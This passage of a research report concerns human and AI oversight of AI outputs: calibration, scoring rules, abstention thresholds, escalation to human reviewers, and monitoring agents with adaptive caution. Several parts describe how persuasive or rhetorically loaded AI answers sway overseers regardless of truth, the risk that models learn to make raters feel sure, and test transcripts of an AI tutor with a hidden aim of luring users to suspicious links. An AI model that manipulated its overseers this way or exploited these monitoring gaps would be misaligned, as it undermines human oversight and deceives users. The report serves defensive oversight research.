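It makes sense for participants to become somewhat more confident when they first see the answer. Someone who knows nothing about surgery, but knows that the adviser is right three times in four, should be 75% confident in what it says. But someone who then does research, finds relevant evidence and weighs it well should, on average, lose confidence in a false claim. Participants' written explanations suggest *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Several treated finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One wrote, "The only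 conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Their research raised their confidence less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so their final confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 answered only 12 of the questions wrong, and misleading sources may be unusually common on those questions. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 suggested for those 12 were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that reviewers who spend longer checking are justified in being more confident. An overseer's confidence after checking can reflect how much supporting material they found, and a persuasive wrong answer can have plenty of it.

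Presentation can move verdicts too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in an average debate.

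Only 30% of the readers could say afterwards which side had used such a device. Readers who could identify that side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. A reader who doesn't notice the manipulation has no reason to lower their stated confidence because of it. Readers were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% compared with 41%), but there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which it spoke first may have been easier.

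### Asking for a probability

Some of these problems come from how researchers asked about confidence. Carro and colleagues used a scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", and Rahman and colleagues used a rating from 0 to 100. On a question with two answers, someone who rates their own choice 30 is reporting a feeling, since a 30% probability would mean the other answer was more likely. It is better to ask overseers for the probability that their verdict is right and to explain that 50% means they have no idea.

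The overseer should give a first probability before seeing any advice, including the verdict of an AI judge. The first number records what the person knew unaided, and comparing it with the final number shows the effect of the advice. In 223 sessions reported by Rahman and colleagues, the adviser argued against the judge's first answer. We can calculate from the published percentages that the judge switched to the adviser's answer in about 133 of them and was then right 47% of the time. In the other 90 or so, the judge kept the first answer, which was right 77% of the time. Switched answers were therefore less reliable, and a final confidence score alone would not have shown that the judge had switched. The adviser in these sessions was right only 37% of the time, so with a better adviser, switched answers could be the more reliable ones.

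The form should also offer "cannot judge" as an ordinary answer. Carro et al. and Liu et al. required every participant to choose a side, which is reasonable when measuring accuracy but trains people to guess. Reviewers who choose "cannot judge" should not lose pay, face extra paperwork or fall behind a quota of verdicts. A developer can prevent overuse by also asking for a best guess and a short reason, at least on test cases. If a reviewer's best guesses are right 95% of the time on cases marked "cannot judge", the reviewer is abstaining too readily.

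Payment matters because some schemes reward people for misreporting what they believe. Liu and colleagues paid a bonus of $0.50 for the right verdict, which encouraged careful reading but gave nobody a financial reason to report an honest confidence. A *proper scoring rule* does. Under such a rule, people get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score has this property, which follows from splitting the squared gap into two parts as before. Someone who believes the verdict has a probability q of being right, and reports p, expects a score of

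(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest, at zero, when p = q. Someone who is 70% sure expects a score of 0.21 if they say "70%", 0.25 if they say "50%" and 0.30 if they say "100%".

Squaring the gap between the reported probability and the outcome is essential, because using the unsquared gap as the penalty would reward exaggeration. Someone who is 70% confident would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying "70%" and only 0.30 for saying "100%".

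Michael and colleagues used another proper scoring rule, the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule penalizes confident errors much more severely. A judge who gave the correct answer 50% scored −1, and one who gave it 5% scored about −4.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 with a human adviser, so those with a human adviser would have scored better on average by answering "50%" at once and stopping.

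A proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting only for people who want the best average score. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour and used the scores to rank them on a leaderboard. Someone who cares only about coming first may do better by exaggerating their confidence, because over a small number of questions a person who exaggerates and gets lucky will outscore one who reports honestly. A small payment tied to each score avoids this problem. No scoring rule corrects a mistaken belief, so a participant who has wrongly convinced himself that GPT-4 is right will honestly report 95% confidence.

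### Training and weighting raters

Feedback can change the beliefs themselves. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgements per session and then showed them in detail how well their probabilities matched the results. Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over to some related tasks but not to others. An overseer trained on general-knowledge questions may therefore be little better calibrated when reviewing code.

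Training cases should resemble the real work and have labels that do not depend on the overseer. A developer can mix them into the daily stream at a known rate and show the correct answer soon after each verdict. This also gives auditors practice with rare failures, because an auditor who would otherwise see 50 harmful cases a year can see 50 in a week. Harmful cases will then seem more common than they are, so the developer has to tell auditors the real rate. The final test must use new cases.

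Even trained overseers will differ, so their verdicts need to be combined. For each question, Khan and colleagues added up several judges' confidence in each answer. This raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, depending on the version, and did better than a plain majority vote. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, groups were right 65.3% of the time with votes weighted by confidence and 62.5% with equal votes. Those percentages are consistent with 72 groups, in which case weighting added only two right decisions. Most of the gain in both studies came from having several judges.

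UK AISI lists as an open question whether such weights would improve the training of AI systems. A developer could give less weight to a rater's less confident verdicts, or less weight to raters whose confidence has been less accurate in the past. For raters with independent errors and a known accuracy p, the best weight in a vote between two answers is

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the second to outvote one of the first. If the first rater claims 90% but is right 70% of the time, the weight should be 0.85, and three of the 60% raters can outvote them. The developer therefore needs each rater's past record to correct their stated confidence before converting it to a weight.

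Calibration alone is the wrong basis for choosing between raters, since Overseer A would get the top score. The Brier score is better, provided that all raters have judged equally hard cases. Records are also slow to build. After 50 labelled verdicts, a rater with an observed accuracy of 80% could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 69% to 91%, so the raters' weights should stay close to equal at first.

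Weighting by confidence could also train the model to make raters feel sure, because confident approvals would earn it the most reward. The detective debates suggest that style can persuade people without better evidence. None of the experiments described here trained a model on weighted human verdicts, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### Pressure to answer and failure to notice

Some overseers give a wrong verdict on a case they know is beyond them, because the form seems to require an answer or their manager or the other reviewers seem to expect one. Others don't realise that they are missing anything. Recchia and colleagues' participants included both kinds. One found a legal question hard to understand, admitted that the research had not settled it, and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Other participants cited their research as proof of a wrong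 answer.

The two leave different traces in the data:

| What the developer records | Pressure to answer | Failure to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Private probability behind a wrong verdict | Close to 50% | High |
| Effect of adding "cannot judge" to the form | Many more abstentions | Little change |
| Written reasons | Admit doubt | List supporting evidence |
| Effect of a deadline or a required consensus | More firm verdicts with no rise in private probability | Little change |

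An experiment can measure how often overseers give unsupported verdicts because they feel pressure to answer, and how often because they fail to notice that evidence is missing. The developer removes the decisive evidence from 100 cases and randomly assigns overseers to a form with or without a "cannot judge" option. Suppose that overseers without the option give a verdict on all 100 cases, while those with it abstain on 60 and give confident verdicts on the other 40. Pressure to answer then accounts for 60 of the unsupported verdicts, and failure to notice the missing evidence accounts for 40. Overseers who fear looking incompetent may avoid the option, and then only the probabilities they report privately show their doubt.

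Human panels should record each member's probability privately, before and after they talk. Carro and colleagues had panels of three AI judges discuss a case after reading a debate about it. During the discussion, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer when the panel was allowed to disagree, compared with 53.8% when it had to agree. The researchers did not collect final confidences from the panels that had to agree, so nobody can tell how many of those judges were persuaded and how many merely gave in.

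Pressure is the easier fault to correct because the overseer already has the relevant information and only needs permission to report it. An overseer who doesn't notice the gap won't choose "cannot judge" even when the form includes that option. In those cases, the developer needs to give the overseer feedback on planted examples or use a rule that sends all cases of that type to someone else, regardless of how sure the overseer feels.

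## Setting the threshold below which the overseer abstains

Once an overseer's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, the developer has to choose the confidence level below which it abstains. The developer can either calculate this threshold from how bad an error is compared with an abstention, which requires calibrated confidence, or set it by counting errors on labelled cases, which works even without calibration.

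### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 20, an abstention costs 1 and a right verdict costs nothing. The unit could be an hour of an expert's time, if judging an escalated case takes one hour and repairing the damage from an error takes twenty. If a verdict has probability p of being right, accepting it costs on average

(1 − p) × 20

Abstaining costs 1 whatever p is. The overseer should therefore abstain when (1 − p) × 20 is more than 1, which means when the chance of error exceeds 5%. In general,

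threshold = 1 − (cost of an abstention ÷ cost of a wrong verdict)

Chow's rule for rejecting printed characters can also set the confidence below which an overseer abstains from a verdict. If an error is 4 times as bad as an abstention, the threshold is 75%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

The two kinds of error often deserve different penalties. If the penalty is 100 for approving an unsafe output, 5 for blocking a safe one and 1 for abstaining, the overseer should answer "safe" only when the chance that the output is unsafe is at most 1%. It can answer "unsafe" when the chance that the output is safe is at most 20%. Otherwise it should abstain.

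The rule works as long as each estimated probability falls on the correct side of the threshold, even if the estimate isn't exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, because the system accepts the verdict either way.

Overseer B shows how much harm miscalibrated confidence can do. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10 and an abstention a penalty of 1, so the threshold is 90%. If B reports its true accuracy (95% on 600 cases and 57.5% on the other 400), it accepts 600 verdicts, 30 of them wrong, and abstains on 400, for a total penalty of 700. If it reports 99% and 90%, it accepts everything and makes 200 errors, for a penalty of 2,000. Sending every case to the expert would carry a penalty of 1,000, so the developer would be better off doing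 that than using B with inflated confidence.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved a general version of this. An overseer that overstates every probability by the same amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount, and its expected loss grows with the size of the bias. With a threshold of 95% and a bias of 10 points, the overseer accepts verdicts that are only 85% likely to be right. In the first example, each such verdict has an expected loss of 3, three times the loss from abstaining.

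### Leaving the decision to the model

A developer could also state the costs in the prompt and let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking or a lender approved a loan. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. Most prompts gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for cases of that kind, to separate this choice from the model's beliefs about its own accuracy.

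When the prompt didn't mention costs, the models differed widely in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Llama 3.3 70B's fitted escalation rate stayed above 50% at every accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted how readily it escalated.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so the models should escalate when their confidence is below 75%. The table shows the share of decisions that followed this rule.

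| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning, costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Both models did best when they were given the costs and could reason at greater length, but even then GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Training appeared to work much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The model then decided correctly almost every time, even on a set of film preferences left out of training. But when they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the two sets they checked, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as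 much as escalating. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly.

So the training taught the model to apply Chow's rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. A line of code can apply the rule, but estimating that probability is difficult, and a developer who can't do it reliably needs another way to set the threshold.

### Counting errors on labelled cases

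The alternative is to choose a target for the selective error, such as 5%, and find the lowest threshold that meets it on a *calibration set*, a sample of cases with reference labels. The error rate at a given threshold differs from task to task, so the developer has to measure it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when a judge model called JEV gave its verdict a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong 2.1% of the time on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, and 6.5% of the time on the harder pairs in JudgeBench.

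The obvious method is to choose the lowest threshold at which the share of errors in the calibration set is within the target, but this *point estimate* is unreliable. If the target is 5% and the true error at some threshold is slightly higher, the observed error will still fall below 5% by chance in nearly half of all calibration sets. Trying many thresholds increases the risk of choosing one that met the target only by chance. Badshah and colleagues tested the method on twelve combinations of judge and dataset with a target of 10%. The error on new cases, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data, exceeded the target in all twelve, by 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

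Researchers can run into the same problem when they report results. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used a panel of AI judges to predict the outcomes of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product. Keeping only verdicts with a clear majority raised Cohen's kappa from 0.14 to 0.29, at 49% coverage. According to the paper, part of the improvement may be luck, because this threshold was one of four examined.

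Jung and colleagues avoid both problems by requiring a safety margin and testing the thresholds in a fixed order. The developer chooses a target error and a level of assurance, here 5% and 90%, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the overseer's verdict and confidence on every case in the calibration set, and mark each verdict as right or wrong by the reference label.
2. Start with a strict threshold. Count the verdicts at or above it and the errors among them.
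3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate that would still produce so few errors at least 10% of the time. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of errors in a given number of independent cases.
4. If the bound is at or below the target, lower the threshold a little and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. At the first threshold where the bound exceeds the target, stop and use the previous one.

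The table shows an invented example.

| Threshold | Accepted verdicts | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.8% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.0% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 4.7% | Yes |
| 0.85 | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 5.6% | No |
| 0.80 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 6.5% | Not tested |

The procedure stops at 0.85 and returns a threshold of 0.90. Using a point estimate would have lowered the threshold to 0.80, where the true error could easily be 6%.

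The fixed order keeps the chance of ending at a threshold whose true error is above 5% to at most 10%, however many thresholds the developer tests. To end at such a threshold, the procedure must first pass the earliest one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 10%. A developer who wanted to pick freely among 100 thresholds would have to divide the 10% among them, so each test would need 135 accepted verdicts without an error to certify 5%, instead of 45.

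If the first threshold accepts only ten verdicts, the upper bound on the error rate will be about 21% even when all ten are right, and the procedure will stop immediately. The developer therefore has to start at a threshold that accepts enough cases, and choose it without looking at the errors.

The same approach works with a separate threshold for each kind of verdict. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from the open-source software library MAPIE, simulates a judge that decides whether answers contain made-up information. At least 80% of its "made-up" verdicts should be right. When the thresholds were chosen by point estimate, the judge never abstained, and 82.8% of these verdicts were right on the calibration set but only 80.6% on new cases. With a safety margin, the judge abstained on 8% of cases and was right on 87.3% of its "made-up" verdicts.

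### How many labels a guarantee takes

If the calibration set contains no errors among n accepted verdicts, the upper bound is the rate R at which n right verdicts in a row would have a probability of exactly 10%:

(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.1

Solving for n gives the smallest number of accepted verdicts that can certify a given error rate with 90% assurance. That number is 45 for an error rate of at most 5%, 230 for 1% and 2,302 for 0.1%.

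Each error raises the number of accepted verdicts needed to certify an error rate of 5%, with the first raising it from 45 to 77. In 300 accepted verdicts, at most nine can be wrong. An overseer with a true error rate of 5% would make nine or fewer errors only 6.5% of the time, which is acceptable, but ten or fewer 11.2% of the time, which is too often.

These figures count accepted verdicts, so an overseer that accepts half its cases needs about twice as many labels. An overseer's true error rate also has to be clearly below the target, or the overseer will often fail the test. With a true error rate of 3%, it has about a 60% chance of making nine or fewer errors in 300 accepted verdicts.

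When the target error rate is very low, label quality also limits what can be certified. If experts mislabel one case in 500, a perfect overseer will appear to make four or five errors in 2,302 verdicts and will fail certification at a 0.1% error rate. A developer who can tolerate only one error in a thousand will therefore seldom be able to show, by counting errors, that an overseer meets that standard.

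With more labels, the overseer can also abstain less, because the safety margin shrinks. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV passed cases to GPT-6 when it was unsure. When the number of labels used to set the threshold rose from 96 to 384, the median share of cases it passed on fell from 32% to 13%, and the measured error fell from 5.2% to 2.9%.

### How the method did in tests

Jung and colleagues tested their procedure on TL;DR, a collection of summaries that several people had compared in pairs. They set a target of 90% agreement with the majority of annotators and required 90% assurance of meeting it. They used 500 cases for calibration and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits. The judges were GPT-4-turbo and two weaker models from the same period, so the coverage figures are mainly of historical interest.

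| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, point estimate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Calibrated cascade of three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The threshold in the second row was set as if GPT-4-turbo's confidence were perfectly calibrated. It met the target in fewer than half of the runs. On a set of chatbot answers, the same approach met an 85% target in 0.1% of runs.

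In the last two rows, the cascade covered only two percentage points less than the point estimate but met the target almost twice as often. The two methods also used different judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety margin. But the point estimate met the target about half the time, as one would expect from a method that aims exactly at it.

Each of the three judges in the cascade has its own threshold, set on the cases that the cheaper judges before it abstained on. To keep the overall chance of failure at 10%, Jung and colleagues allow each judge a third of that. A judge then needs 67 error-free verdicts instead of 45 to certify an error rate of at most 5%.

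An overseer may have other options before it abstains. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when it is uncertain and abstains only if it is still uncertain. Its threshold is meant to keep the selective error within the target with high probability. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), a judge picking the best of several answers first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the best one. It then chooses an answer only if it can certify the choice. If it can't, a person who takes over has fewer answers to read.

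### SCOPE and guarantees that hold on average

SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, has a smaller safety margin. It accepts as many verdicts as possible while keeping

(errors + 1) ÷ accepted verdicts ≤ target

With a target error rate of 5%, this allows 14 errors in 300 accepted verdicts, whereas the binomial bound allows nine. It also requires only 20 error-free verdicts to accept anything, compared with 45 for the binomial bound.

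SCOPE's smaller margin comes with a weaker guarantee. If 100 developers each drew their own calibration set and used the method of Jung and colleagues, about 90 or more of them should get a selective error within the target. SCOPE is meant to keep the average error across all 100 within the target, so many individual developers could exceed it. A developer who will calibrate only once, for an important use, should prefer the guarantee from Jung and colleagues.

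Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on the same twelve combinations of judge and dataset. With a target error of 0.10, the average error was between 0.097 and 0.099 in all twelve. Coverage ranged from 24.6% for the smallest model on MT-Bench to 98.3% for a larger one on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, where the models' confidence was hardly better than chance at finding errors, the two models tested covered only 2.3% and 11.4% of cases.

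Individual runs varied more. The specialised judge Skywork-Critic had an average error of 0.098 on MT-Bench, with a standard deviation of 0.023, so errors above 0.12 can't have been unusual. Some of that variation comes from measuring the error on a limited number of test cases.

Badshah and colleagues also give a proof that the average error stays within the target, but the proof has a gap. It treats the calibration cases and the new case as interchangeable even after the threshold has been fitted to the calibration cases alone. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time and its confidence figures are random. Whatever the threshold, 12% of its accepted verdicts will be wrong, so with a target of 10%, none should be accepted. But SCOPE will accept some verdicts whenever the ten most confident calibration cases contain no error, which happens 28% of the time. The binomial method would accept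 verdicts from this judge in at most 10% of calibrations. SCOPE's good results are therefore evidence about judges whose confidence carries some information, and a developer should check that a judge meets this condition before using SCOPE.

On MT-Bench, SCOPE covered between 25% and 54% of cases, compared with 17% to 23% for the method of Jung and colleagues. Most of this difference may come from the confidence signals, because Badshah and colleagues gave Jung's method a signal with only three possible values. It could therefore accept either only the unanimous verdicts or a much larger block of verdicts.

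With Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, SCOPE's coverage was 36% with 50 calibration labels, 50% with 200 and 55% with 1,000. Reversing a random 5% of the labels cut coverage from 55% to 15%, and reversing 10% cut it to 2%. The error on correctly labelled test cases stayed below the target throughout, so random mistakes in the labels make the overseer abstain more but do not make it unsafe.

### What the guarantee covers

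Systematic mistakes in the labels are more dangerous because both methods guarantee only agreement with the reference labels. If the experts share the overseer's false beliefs, the count of errors will be too low, and the threshold will let those mistakes through.

The guarantee is also an average over accepted cases. Suppose an overseer accepts 900 routine verdicts with an error rate of 2% and 100 verdicts on security flaws with an error rate of 30%. It makes 48 errors in 1,000 verdicts, which meets a 5% target. But with the costs from the first example, each security verdict costs 6 on average, while abstaining would cost 1. Under Chow's rule, the overseer would abstain on all 100 because the rule applies to each case separately, and the total cost would fall from 960 to 460. A developer can get closer to this lower cost by setting a separate threshold for each type of case, but each type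 then needs its own calibration set.

The guarantee also does not cover the cases on which the overseer abstains, which tend to be harder. In an experiment by Jung and colleagues, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on accepted cases, compared with 82% on cases where the overseer abstained. A developer who compares two AI systems using only accepted verdicts is therefore comparing them mostly on easier cases.

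The guarantee also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set, so that their order carries no information. A threshold set on one kind of case may fail on another. Exchangeability is especially doubtful when the overseer watches an AI agent, because each of the agent's actions changes the situation in which it chooses the next one.

### Adjusting the threshold during a sequence of actions

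Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed threshold with a level of caution that changes after every action. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing or asking a human. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score every proposal. An action's *concern* is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

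usefulness − caution × concern

After the action, the system observes how much harm it did, from 0 to 1, and updates its caution:

new caution = old caution + step size × (harm − target)

With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a fully harmful action raises caution by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions cancel out one harmful one, so if caution stays roughly level over a long period, about one action in 20 is harmful.

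Overman and Bayati proved that after T actions

average harm ≤ target + [(C − c) ÷ step size + 1] ÷ T

Here c is the starting level of caution, and C is the level at which the system always chooses the default. The result holds without exchangeability, even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it becomes useful only after many actions. If C is 1 and c is 0, the allowance above the target is 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 1.1 points after 1,000. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the measured rates of harmful actions stayed close to their targets.

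Unlike a selective error, the target here is an average over all actions, including the defaults, which count as harmless. If the system chooses the default half the time, an overall harm rate of 5% means that 10% of the other actions are harmful.

The method also requires measuring how much harm each action did. Overman and Bayati show that it tolerates limited delays and random errors in these measurements, but in many real uses nobody checks most actions afterwards. The default must actually be safe. Because caution rises only after something has gone wrong, the method can't prevent the first serious accident. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions.

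## Escalating the cases on which the overseer abstains

Wherever a developer sets the threshold, some cases fall below it, and another judge has to decide them. The examples so far have mostly assumed an expert who is always right, which guarantees an improvement. With a real judge, the result depends on how well that judge does on those particular cases:

gain in accuracy = share of cases escalated × (next judge's accuracy on them − first judge's accuracy on them)

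The accepted cases don't appear in the formula because their verdicts stay the same. Suppose an overseer escalates 20% of its cases and would have been right on 60% of those. If the next judge is right on 75% of them, overall accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. If the next judge is right on only 50%, accuracy falls by 2 points, and the developer still pays for the escalation. Only the next judge's accuracy on the escalated cases matters, so a judge who is less accurate than the overseer across all cases can still raise overall accuracy.

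### Comparing the two judges

A confidence threshold escalates the cases on which the first judge is weakest, regardless of who receives them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed *learning to defer*, arguing that a system should also consider how accurate and how biased the person receiving the case is.

The rule follows from comparing expected costs. Let p₁ be the chance that the first judge is right on a case and p₂ the chance that the next judge is. Accepting the first verdict costs (1 − p₁) × (cost of an error) on average. Escalating costs (1 − p₂) × (cost of an error), plus the cost of the escalation itself. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

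p₂ − p₁ > cost of escalation ÷ cost of an error

If the next judge is never wrong, p₂ is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. Otherwise the two rules can disagree. Suppose an error incurs a loss of 20 and an escalation a loss of 1, so the gap must exceed 5 percentage points. An AI judge is 70% confident about whether a joke would offend people in a certain town and 70% confident about a question in organic chemistry. Reviewers from the town are right about such jokes 90% of the time and about such chemistry questions 65% of the time. Chow's rule escalates both cases, while learning to defer escalates only the joke.

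It is hard to estimate p₂ before asking the next judge. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treat "ask the expert" as one more answer the model can give. They train the model on cases that have both the reference label and the expert's answer. With enough such cases and a flexible enough model, the method approaches the best possible division of work between the model and the expert. But a developer needs a long record of the expert's answers, including wrong ones, and the record goes out of date if the expert improves or gets tired.

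### Fact-checking with crowd workers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the simpler rule, a threshold on the AI's confidence, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The overseer had to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users was accurate. The reference label was the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, that searched the web before answering. The researchers sampled it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and used the share of the rest that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. The human judges were crowd workers who could also search the web. Each sentence got 5.5 human ratings on average, and the researchers took the majority rating as the human verdict.

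The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majorities on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same majorities, which is still below the AI.) Handing all the work to people would therefore have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. The formula gives

280 ÷ 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

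and 87.7% plus 1.6 points is the 89.3% that Jain and colleagues measured. It amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts.

We can calculate from these figures that the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and people on about 82%. The AI's accuracy was therefore about 32 points lower on the doubtful cases than on the confident ones, while people's was only 11 points lower. People could help because the sentences that were hard for the AI were not as hard for them.

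Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

A more serious limitation for oversight is that the people at the end of the chain could hardly abstain. The form offered "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions asked raters to avoid it, and the researchers counted it as a wrong verdict. The 71.3% therefore reflects both knowledge and guesses. With only two possible labels, a judge who knew the answer for 43% of the sentences and tossed a coin for the rest would also score about 71%.

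### A broader test with almost no gain

Rishub Jain also directed a second study, in which the same idea helped very little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,586 items from eight collections, including questions that require web searches, questions about long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science questions, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. The researchers used 40% of the items to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and tested on the remaining 952.

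GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items, and majorities of crowd workers were right on 49.9%. The best way of routing items between them scored 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four items, which were three web-search questions and one science question according to the published breakdown. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true effect may be zero.

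Perfect routing could have gained much more. The AI was wrong and the human majority was right on 8.9% of the items, so escalating exactly those would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. Low AI confidence was a poor guide to these items. The 122 test items that the researchers had selected for low confidence were hard for people too. GPT-5-mini was right on 37.7% of them and people on 35.2%, so escalating all of them would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 points.

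Two of the routing rules also used people's stated confidence, for example by taking the human answer only when the person was sure and the AI was not. Such rules can choose the better of two answers, but they can't save reviewers any work, because the reviewer has to answer before the rule applies.

Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing or correcting confidence on the three collections of possibly deceptive transcripts, and the AUROC stayed close to 0.5, no better than chance. Yet people and the AI differed most usefully on these cases. In one collection, an AI tutor sometimes had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to open a suspicious link. The cases that only people caught involved social manipulation, such as steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while those that only GPT-5-mini caught involved technical threats, such as links disguised as educational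 material. Sending each kind of threat to the judge who is better at it might therefore work where confidence does not, as learning to defer would suggest. Xu and colleagues noticed the pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards, so it still needs to be tested on new transcripts.

The results probably differ mainly because of which questions the raters were able to answer. Jain and colleagues' raters had only one kind of question, which a patient person can often settle with a search engine. Xu and colleagues' raters were not specialists either, but they also had to answer graduate-level chemistry questions, and a layperson is no more reliable on those when the AI is unsure. Xu and colleagues' web-search questions are the most similar to Jain and colleagues' task. Routing raised accuracy on them from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost the same gain as in the earlier study, although the difference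 is only three questions out of 180.

A developer should therefore calculate the gain separately for each type of case, because an average over mixed tasks can hide that people help on one type and do harm on another.

### What the reviewer should see

The person who receives an escalated case often gets some help from the AI. Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of raters different amounts of the AI judge's output and compared them with a group that got none. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 doubtful sentences. The figure marked "about" is derived from the other figures in its row.

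| What raters saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong. Adding its confidence score did not prevent this, and showing only a verdict and a confidence score also made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing raters only quoted evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A bonus for accuracy did not eliminate the over-reliance.

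Jain and colleagues then collected enough ratings with quoted evidence to take majority votes. The majority votes were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and using them for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join the new round, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

A later round supports this suspicion. By then, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Routing cases to a majority vote of these raters gave 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, so the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered the result to 88.9%. Help that suits new reviewers may be useless or harmful six months later, so the developer has to test it again.

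The broader study found similar over-reliance. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the low-confidence items, with explanations, and individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points on items the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on items it had answered incorrectly, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

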